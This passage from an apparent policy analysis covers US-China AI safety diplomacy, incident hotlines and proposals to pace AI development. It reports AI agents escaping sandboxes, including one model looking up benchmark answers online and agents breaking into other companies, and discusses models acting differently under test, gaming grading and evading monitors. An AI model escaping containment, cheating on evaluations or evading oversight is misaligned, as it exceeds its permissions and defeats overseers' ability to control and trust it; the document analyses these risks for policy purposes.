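The Americans didn't need a deal with Beijing to test K3, and they can download any open-weight model. Chinese evaluators have less access, because the best American models are closed and Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear someone could use Mythos against China and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. They might well ask for access in talks on testing, but Washington would be unlikely to grant it.

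Sheehan's suggestions at Brookings avoid some of these problems. He suggests that specialists discuss how to test for loss of control, what to do about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs run risky experiments. Models from labs in both countries have recently escaped sandboxes. OpenAI's models escaped one before they broke into Hugging Face, and K3 escaped one to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Knowing how to build a better sandbox does not make a model better at hacking. Specialists can also discuss the principles without sharing the plans of a particular lab's sandbox, which would help an intruder.

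### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reports that the two delegations at the May summit discussed a protocol on best practices for keeping "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Officials could agree on which abilities call for extra care before release, compare ways of protecting model weights from theft, and warn each other about criminal groups. The subject suits both governments because neither wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon, and both could keep the same AI abilities for their own armed forces and spies.

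Open-weight models are the hard part. American labs mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese labs give many of theirs away, and this openness is central to China's global AI strategy. If a Chinese lab publishes a model that is good at hacking, American officials see a weapon that anyone can download. But if the Americans ask the lab to stop, Chinese officials can reasonably suspect them of trying to get rid of a cheap competitor. The first Chinese principle, on separating threats from competition, applies to this dispute.

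American policy has made the request harder to defend. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its secret review framework but used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. American technology companies had objected to action against the Chinese models. So in September 2026, American labs faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese labs did.

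Moonshot has since shown what a lab can do without an agreement. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
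| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved well over twice as many as K3. The cuts took away only a sixth of the gain of about 57 points that the new model would otherwise have made on its predecessor, probably because finding and exploiting a flaw depends largely on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

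The cuts don't seem to have weakened Moonshot's model much in other areas. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This is encouraging for diplomats because it suggests a lab can hold back one dangerous ability without giving up general progress. It does not show that the released model is safe, since 81% is a high score on a test of real flaws.

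Moonshot designed and marked its own test. Talks could establish a common one, so that outsiders could compare Moonshot's results with those of other labs. Talks could also set an expectation that every leading lab make similar cuts to its training data. Moonshot's caution does less to prevent misuse while criminals can use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the one Moonshot released. The governments could share broad categories of data to remove instead of an exact list, which hackers could use to decide what to study.

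### Publishing research on control

The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (keeping the model in check even if it pursues other aims). It argues that this knowledge gives no lasting advantage over a rival. If an American lab found a reliable way to keep its models obedient and hid the method, a Chinese lab might build an uncontrollable model, and Americans would suffer too.

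The think tank would consider publishing American safety methods even if China did not reciprocate. Chinese labs could build these methods into their open-weight models, which people around the world download. Safety methods are an unusual subject for diplomacy, because a country can gain from sharing its own even if it gets nothing in return.

But safety research is sometimes hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A method that makes an AI agent follow orders more faithfully would also make it a better product or weapon. Publishing exactly how a lab watches for misbehaviour could help people evade the monitoring, and future models might learn about it from their training data. Labs would probably have to publish general methods and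 keep their own monitoring settings private.

Some of this exchange already happens unofficially. In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI systems (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026, in *Ahead of Beijing*). Karson Elmgren explained how developers can use several layers of monitoring, study a model's inner workings and use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent, presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts decide in advance which warning signs would suggest that people are losing control, then watch for them. The three Americans found enough interest to think that a structured dialogue was possible.

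A government declaration could still help even if scientists can already do this. Chan said at Brookings that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China". A Chinese researcher takes less of a risk in sharing a worrying result with Americans if Xi's government has endorsed such exchanges. Official endorsement also reduces the risk for an American at a lab that worries about losing secrets to China.

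### Military uses beyond nuclear weapons

The Lima sentence of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats it as a base for further cooperation and ranks it above anything else the two countries had achieved together on a common problem in the previous 15 years. That ranking overlooks the 2015 cyber agreement, among others, but Lima showed that the two countries could agree on wording about military AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent claimed that the presidents want humans involved in major military decisions, which would extend the idea well beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that he presented human involvement as something the competition over AI would not affect.

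For "human involvement" to be more than a phrase, the governments would have to settle at least four points:

- **Which decisions it covers.** They could name particular acts, such as firing on a crewed ship or attacking the satellites that warn of a nuclear launch, instead of relying on the word "major".
- **Who decides.** It should be someone with the authority to refuse and the responsibility for what follows.
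- **What that person knows, and how much time they have.** A commander who has ten seconds and sees only the machine's recommendation is hardly making a decision.
- **What happens if nobody answers.** The system could hold its fire by default, perhaps with an exception for shooting down an incoming missile.

Officers could start by exchanging written policies and working through hypothetical cases, such as two drones colliding near Taiwan. Both countries would gain if this prevented an accident from turning into a battle. A Chinese scholar interviewed by Fudan University warned that AI errors in combat could harm civilians and worsen international conflicts, and called for clear red lines on military use. The scholar also blamed the United States for building AI deeply into its armed forces, so even a discussion of shared dangers could easily turn into an argument about who caused them.

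If one side explains where a human must approve an attack, the other learns where its enemy will be slow and might design weapons to strike during the delay. The governments could limit this risk by discussing a few kinds of action instead of particular weapons. They would also need different negotiators, because Bessent and He Lifeng negotiate about trade and cannot speak for their countries' armed forces.

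### The quarrel over distillation

To distil a stronger model, a lab collects that model's best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3 and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Alibaba has not responded to Anthropic's separate accusation about fraudulent accounts. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese official newspaper, attributed Anthropic's demands in May to an expensive company's anxiety about cheaper competitors. That may be one of Anthropic's motives, but it does not rebut the charge that Chinese labs copied its models.

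Distillation also matters for safety. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why. Anthropic's filters block questions about advanced cyberattacks, so a lab copying Claude's answers would collect few on that subject. If this is right, the filters made the hacking ability harder to copy. But the protection did not last long. About three months after K3 came out, Moonshot had a version that solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test.

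The two Chinese principles do not settle whether distillation belongs in a safety dialogue. American officials can call it a security threat because it spreads dangerous abilities to labs with weaker safeguards, while Chinese officials can call it ordinary competition that American companies want their government to suppress. The Center for American Progress recommends keeping both distillation and export controls from taking over the talks, so that officials can spend the time on loss of control over AI.

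Other retaliation has made that harder. American officials have considered security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. A commentary from Tsinghua University warns that a cycle of such measures could undermine the dialogue both governments want.

### Should the United States trade chips for safety?

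Export controls are the other dispute that keeps dominating the talks. China objects to the chip controls and the United States wants safer Chinese models, so a trade may seem natural. The United States would ease the controls, and China would promise stricter testing or fewer dangerous releases.

The best argument for trading the controls while they still constrain China is that they may soon lose their value. Jeffrey Ding warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that they could speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and make future controls less effective. He thinks this matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to have a major effect.

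Some Americans would like to sell China more chips anyway. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the Trump administration's argument that strict controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. An article in Just Security makes a similar case for selling chips that do not compromise fundamental American advantages. If these arguments are right, the United States would give up little by trading chips for promises about safety, but it might not get much in return. China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy with a licence, so it is unlikely to make such promises to get them. It would want something better, such as more advanced chips or freer access to computing power abroad.

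Singer and Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, both reject the trade outright. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that China sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, that an agreement would be impossible to verify, and that China would probably break it. The trade is also unequal, because the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China could quietly stop testing its models. Chinese labs would also use the extra computing power to build more capable models, which might be more dangerous.

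A trade would also create a bad incentive. China needs to keep its own AI under control whatever the United States does. If Washington offered concessions in return for that, Chinese officials would have a reason to hold back other precautions until Washington offered more.

McGuire would tighten the controls instead, hoping to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China would then fear American AI enough to accept a serious agreement and keep it. The alternative, he says, is to wait for a disaster like the Cuban missile crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and partially ban nuclear tests.

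McGuire's plan has a weakness at the end. He expects China to want an agreement because it would put at least modest limits on American AI, but a United States with a two-year lead would have little reason to accept those limits.

Rented computing power would be easier to trade than chips. The United States could license a data centre abroad to serve a Chinese lab on condition that the lab published its safety tests, and withdraw the licence if the lab stopped. This would avoid the problem that chips cannot be taken back, but the bad incentive would remain. Neither government is known to have proposed it, and American policy has moved the other way. The rule on renting to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also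 requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

For now, Singer and McGuire both want the dialogue to stick to safety. That will be difficult, because Chinese officials will already be talking to Bessent and can complain to him about chips. Although the Commerce Department issued the November rule, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

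## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other's actions, making accidental conflict less likely. The channel comes with no enforcement or inspections.

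The main argument for a channel is speed. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the concerns of American and Chinese experts whose joint dialogue helps inform official discussions. They fear that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Existing lines between Washington and Beijing have seldom worked that fast. The experts' proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

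### The lines that already exist

The Beijing–Washington hotline, announced in 1998, is a secure telephone link between the presidents. The Defense Telephone Link connects the two militaries. The governments agreed on it in 2008 and added video in 2015. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how China has responded to American calls in past crises, and the record is poor.

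In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in mid-air. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, called the Chinese foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer. Elmgren and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered. The two accounts may both be right, since they describe different phone lines. Prueher was calling a ministry in the same city, so faulty equipment probably doesn't explain the 12-hour delay.

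In February 2023, American forces shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had entered American airspace. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which American officials had thought was meant for exactly this sort of event. Beijing refused the call, and China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

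The link did work in autumn 2020. Chinese commanders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Unofficial contacts passed these fears on to the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

### Who may answer

Freeman and McFarland explain the silences partly by how the Chinese government works. Information flows down from the top, and officials below the leadership have little authority in a crisis. An official who spoke to the Americans without permission could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody answers until the leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, so a better telephone would not have helped Prueher.

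The balloon case is different because China explained its refusal, so it had evidently made a decision. Freeman and McFarland suggest two motives for such refusals. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that embolden Americans to send ships and aircraft close to China. Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring call would waste that chance.

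China took the call in 2020, when it thought it might be attacked and wanted to know what the Americans intended, but refused in 2023, when the Americans wanted an explanation from China. If that pattern holds, an AI channel will work better when an incident harms a Chinese network than when a Chinese system has caused the damage.

Part of the problem may have a technical remedy. Freeman and McFarland pass on a suggestion by Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, for a text-only line that lets the recipient confirm a message has arrived without replying to it, which a junior officer could safely do. Text also gives people time to read carefully, which is one reason Washington and Moscow chose telegraph equipment for their first hotline in 1963. Before then, the Soviet ambassador relied on a messenger to take his telegrams to the Western Union office, and worried that the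 man would stop on the way.

### The designs

Researchers were working on an AI hotline before the governments took up the idea. Lucy Luo, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studied whether one was feasible. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. Its main model is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give notice of some missile launches. An AI version could include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems.

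Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want a narrower channel that would carry only technical facts about emergencies. They also want officials to use it for routine exchanges, so that it works when an emergency comes.

| Question | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Accidents and unexpected behaviour in civilian or military AI, even in a third country | A sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which needs an urgent, large-scale response |
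| What is left out? | No stated exclusions | Slow deterioration of a system, and attacks clearly attributed to a state |
| Who answers? | Top leaders or military officers, if the governments use the existing lines | The State Department with CAISI, and the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration |
| How fast? | Within minutes in the worst case | Faster than existing lines, with no set time |
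| In what format? | Text, with a receipt that does not commit anyone to a reply | A standard template for technical facts |
| How do they authenticate messages? | Not specified | Not specified |

The proposals differ most over the role of the armed forces. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the Chinese military would need to hear from the American military. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts first when it is angry. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, combines the two approaches by having existing defence channels deal with military AI in the physical world and a new standing dialogue handle the rest. The dialogue's members, including people from industry, would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review each incident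 afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea.

Elmgren and Koh chose the State Department and CAISI as the American hosts. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear weapons, and CAISI has testing agreements with the major American labs. For China, they chose the Cyberspace Administration because it has technical staff and is close to the senior leadership. They hope it could pass a notice to specialists without first sending it up the political chain.

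The two accounts of Chinese bureaucracy conflict here. If Freeman and McFarland are right, a specialist at the Cyberspace Administration will not talk to an American until the leadership allows it. The leadership would have to approve in advance a fixed list of things the duty officer may confirm or ask. Without that, the channel would probably repeat the experience of 2001.

It is not clear which Chinese agency would employ the duty officer. On 24 September 2026, a New York Times reporter asked whether China had agreed to an emergency AI line, as Bessent had said. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied it and told the reporter to ask the responsible department, without naming one. The State Council's announcement two days later did not name one either. On the American side, Bessent's Treasury would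 be an odd place for a technical emergency desk.

Neither Ruhl nor Elmgren and Koh explain how a recipient would know a message was genuine. This matters more for AI than it did for missiles, since an AI agent that has broken into a government network might be able to send messages from it, and software can imitate an official's voice. The two governments could exchange encryption keys in person, so that each message carries a signature that only the sender's terminal can produce. They could also keep those terminals off their ordinary networks and have a second official confirm serious messages by telephone. The sender may still be mistaken or lying, though, because a signature proves only where a message came from.

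### An attack on a hospital, hour by hour

Suppose an American lab is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into a Chinese hospital network to use its computers. Doctors can no longer open patient records. The times below are invented, except for the last wait, which is the 12 hours Prueher waited in 2001.

| Hours after the escape | What happens | Where the delay comes from |
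|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent gets out at 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, which is Saturday morning in Beijing | |
| 1 | The hospital's records system fails | |
| 7 | An engineer at the lab notices strange traffic | Nobody was watching the test overnight |
| 11 | The lab confirms that its agent is responsible and stops it | Engineers have to rule out an outside hacker |
| 16 | The lab tells CAISI | Lawyers and executives worry about liability |
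| 20 | The State Department sends a message to Beijing | Several agencies have to agree on the wording |
| 20 | A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt | Almost none |
| 32 | China sends its first questions | The officer needs permission |

The hospital's systems have been down for 31 hours before the two governments exchange anything more than a confirmation of receipt. The lab takes 15 of those hours, American officials take four and Chinese officials take 12. Sending the message takes seconds. By comparison, the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh.

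**Detection.** The hospital knows something is wrong six hours before the lab does. Victims will often notice first, because they see the damage while the developer may see only an odd log entry. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. If Chinese officials asked at hour three whether an American test had gone wrong, CAISI could phone the leading labs that evening, and the lab responsible might find its runaway agent hours sooner. Each lab would need someone on call with the authority to stop a test.

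The lab's lawyers will want to know what happened before they admit to anything, which will delay notice to the government. A legal duty to report within an hour of confirming an escape would remove most of this delay, as would a promise that an early report does not count as an admission of fault.

**The message.** American officials could save time by sending two messages. The first would say only that an AI system under test in the United States may be affecting Chinese networks. The second would follow a template:

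- when the agent escaped, and whether it is still running;
- whether it may have copied itself elsewhere;
- which network addresses and accounts it used, so that the hospital can block them;
- what the senders don't yet know;
- whom Chinese technicians can call.

Before it calls the attack an accident, the State Department has to check whether an American intelligence agency is running its own operation in the same network, since the diplomats might not know about it. If they denied any government role and were wrong, China would have little reason to believe the next message. This check could easily take longer than writing the message.

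Chinese officials would first want to know whether the agent has really stopped, what else it reached, how it got in, and whether the American government ordered the attack. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution (deciding who is responsible) off the channel and have attacks by states handled elsewhere. But at hour 32, nobody in Beijing can be sure whether a state was behind this incident. The rule can work only if every case starts on the channel and moves elsewhere once there is good evidence of a state's involvement.

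Both governments have to make some decisions before anyone is certain what happened. China can disconnect the hospital and block the agent's addresses at once, since it can easily undo both. Putting its military networks on alert is also reversible, but American intelligence may notice and misread it, so China would do well to mention it on the channel. A public accusation is harder to take back, and retaliation is harder still, so a message could usefully delay those decisions. The United States has to decide whether to stop similar tests at other labs, hand over the agent's logs before anyone has studied them, and warn other countries.

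If a Chinese lab's agent hit an American hospital, the delays would have different causes. Chinese officials would have to volunteer that a Chinese company had caused the harm, and they might need the leadership's permission even to ask the lab. American officials would face public pressure to name a culprit within hours. China's past behaviour gives less reason to expect a prompt answer in this case.

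### Objections to a channel

Some opponents of limits on AI do not object to an emergency line. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against letting talks move towards enforceable limits, but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers. The stronger objections concern how a channel might affect a crisis.

A channel could falsely reassure officials, who may take more risks if they believe a call will sort things out. This is the Chinese complaint about seatbelts. Silence could also mislead a government into concluding that the attack was deliberate, when the lab has not yet noticed its mistake. In the hospital case, China would hear nothing for 19 hours after the records system failed. The governments should agree at the start that silence proves nothing, and neither should count on the other to answer. Freeman and McFarland recommend backups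 that are less likely to be cut off in a quarrel, such as quiet regular meetings, unofficial contacts and a nonpartisan American coordinator who stays on when administrations change.

A useful warning also reveals weaknesses. If the agent entered through an unknown flaw in hospital software, the Chinese technicians need to know about the flaw to fix it. But American hospitals may use the same software, and Chinese hackers could then use the flaw to attack them. China would also be showing the Americans how its hospital networks fail. Officials can send network addresses to block immediately and withhold the details of the flaw until the software's maker has a fix, though this leaves the Chinese hospital exposed a little longer. The lab doesn't have to reveal how it built the agent.

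A government could also lie. It might attack a network, blame a runaway agent and gain a day while the other side holds back. It could tell the same lie in a public statement, but on the channel it would have to name a lab, give a time when the agent stopped and answer questions. The victim could check some of those claims against its own records, and if the attack continued after the stated time, it would have reason to doubt the story. But a liar who needs only a few hours might still succeed, so the victim should keep defending its networks whatever the message says. A government might also send a false alarm to see which networks the other rushes to protect.

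The hardest problem is that a government cannot report incidents it does not know about. Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries have weak systems for reporting AI incidents at home. Even the Cyberspace Administration's checks before release might not reveal that an agent had escaped during a lab's internal test. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing in October 2026. Her plan also called for safety standards, independent audits and the reporting of serious failures. Such reporting would probably shorten the delays in the hospital case more than the line would, since almost half of them occurred inside the company.

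Elmgren and Koh would start building the channel anyway, because it is cheap and waiting for good reporting systems may take too long. They also see some signs that China wants to be ready for AI incidents. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists them alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Their argument is persuasive for incidents at large labs, which CAISI or the Cyberspace Administration can telephone, but less so for open-weight models. If a criminal downloads one and runs it on rented computers in a third country, no lab has a log of what it did, and each government may be asking the other what happened.

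## Could the two countries agree to slow AI, and could each check the other?

An agreement to slow AI development would be meant to prevent the incidents that an incident channel helps manage, and it would be much harder to negotiate. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed such an agreement. The ideas for one came from AI companies, their employees and think tanks, nearly all of them American.

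### The call for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading American labs published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

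They worried that labs might soon automate AI research itself, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They did not define the tools, and Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

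OpenAI's leaders were much more doubtful in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The leading labs do have a commercial interest in a limit on everyone, since it would keep each of them from losing ground by slowing down alone and might protect them from smaller rivals.

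*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the most detailed case for slowing down. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thinks a delay would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way. Today's models do both, so researchers can study the problem directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each lab. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

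Amodei still opposes a halt. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### Taking the idea to Beijing

The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to raise the pacing of AI development with China at the September talks. It argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could create some of that time together. They would not need to trust each other, because each has its own reason to care. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank supposes that Chinese leaders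 are confident they can control their own labs and worry more that investor pressure will lead an American lab to rush out a model.

It cites no Chinese official for this guess, though Chinese experts have made a similar complaint in unofficial talks. Its practical advice, which doesn't depend on the guess, is for the Americans to start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, answer questions, and then ask outright whether China is open to developing ways of pacing AI. The two sides would be making sure that a pause was possible if human control began to fail, without having to agree to one.

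The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much more. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used in any training run and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using today's AI. The case for going this far depends on how powerful superintelligence would be. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that he imagines a gap between superintelligence and people like the one between a person and a mouse or an ant. Anyone who could control such a system would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, and if nobody could control it, the result might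 be human extinction.

If Bourgon is right about the gap, slowing the race somewhat would only postpone the danger, unless researchers solved the control problem in the meantime. But a ban on research is far harder to check than a cap on computing power, because a violation may involve nothing more than people working out an idea. A government that doubts superintelligence is near would also see little reason to accept such intrusive checks. Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will does not yet exist.

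### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The measure the two men suggested was perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

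Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

Labs usually report the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

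For pacing AI, limiting perplexity has an advantage over counting chips. A lab that discovers a better training method can build a stronger model on the same chips. A chip count would miss this, but a perplexity limit would catch it, because the stronger model would usually have a lower perplexity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss was measured on a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio may not hold up.

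Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but warns that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would have to offset. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so capping it would give labs a reason to get more out of that stage.

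Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart.

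Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behaved the same way, a year under a cap that kept pretraining from improving would still bring about six months of progress. The slowdown could easily be smaller, since labs would put more effort into everything else. It would be worrying if that effort went into reinforcement learning, because that is where models learn to game their grading.

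Labs could also game a cap by making their models look worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives no probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick. They would need to read the lab's code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether it had hidden abilities.

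Under a cap, labs could also keep discovering better methods without using them, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. A lab could then quickly make up most of the lost ground if the cap ended or if it broke the cap. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the cap, preferably with limits on research into better methods, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers time and the labs could amend a weak standard later.

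Pachocki proposed perplexity limits for companies. Another difficulty with using them between the United States and China is that a common cap favors the country that is behind. Suppose an American lab reaches the cap in January and the best Chinese lab is six months behind. By July, both are at the cap. The American lab may have kept its lead in methods it hasn't used, but a spy could steal those. An American president could ask for a lower cap on China, which China would refuse, or tighten export controls to keep China from reaching the cap, which China would regard as cheating.

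Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

### Would China slow down?

Bessent had already said in September that America could not pause because the Chinese would not. Other opponents add that nobody could monitor or enforce a deal, and that it would weaken the United States against its strongest rival. But Bessent's remark makes American policy depend on what China would do, and the Center for American Progress points out that, if he meant it literally, Chinese cooperation could change his conclusion. It might not, since Trump has other reasons for rejecting global rules on AI.

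The best evidence that China might cooperate is the August post by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian. Besides its two principles for talks, the post raised the possibility of "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. A month earlier, Xi had told the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain under human control, and some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict its own open-weight models if they became dangerous. China could probably enforce a limit on its large companies because regulators already check models before release.

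No Chinese official has publicly proposed a limit on the pace of AI development, and the government's main AI policy is to spread the technology through the economy. The post was about particular dangerous abilities, which a country can regulate while improving its models as fast as it can. When Amodei called in September for pacing AI development, state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering. China is also behind and short of chips, so if it slowed down it would be giving up its chance to catch up.

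Bessent is therefore probably right that China would not pause on its own or accept a freeze that left it behind. There is very little evidence on whether it would accept a limit that bound both countries, and no American official is publicly known to have asked. China might well agree to a common cap because it would allow China to catch up with the United States, but Washington would refuse for the same reason.

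### What can each country see?

Even two willing governments would need a way to catch cheating. Training an advanced model takes many chips, and the chips need buildings, cooling and electricity, all of which are hard to hide.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second, and in a long training run it might manage 40% of that. Twenty thousand of them running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would do:

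20,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 7 × 10^25 calculations

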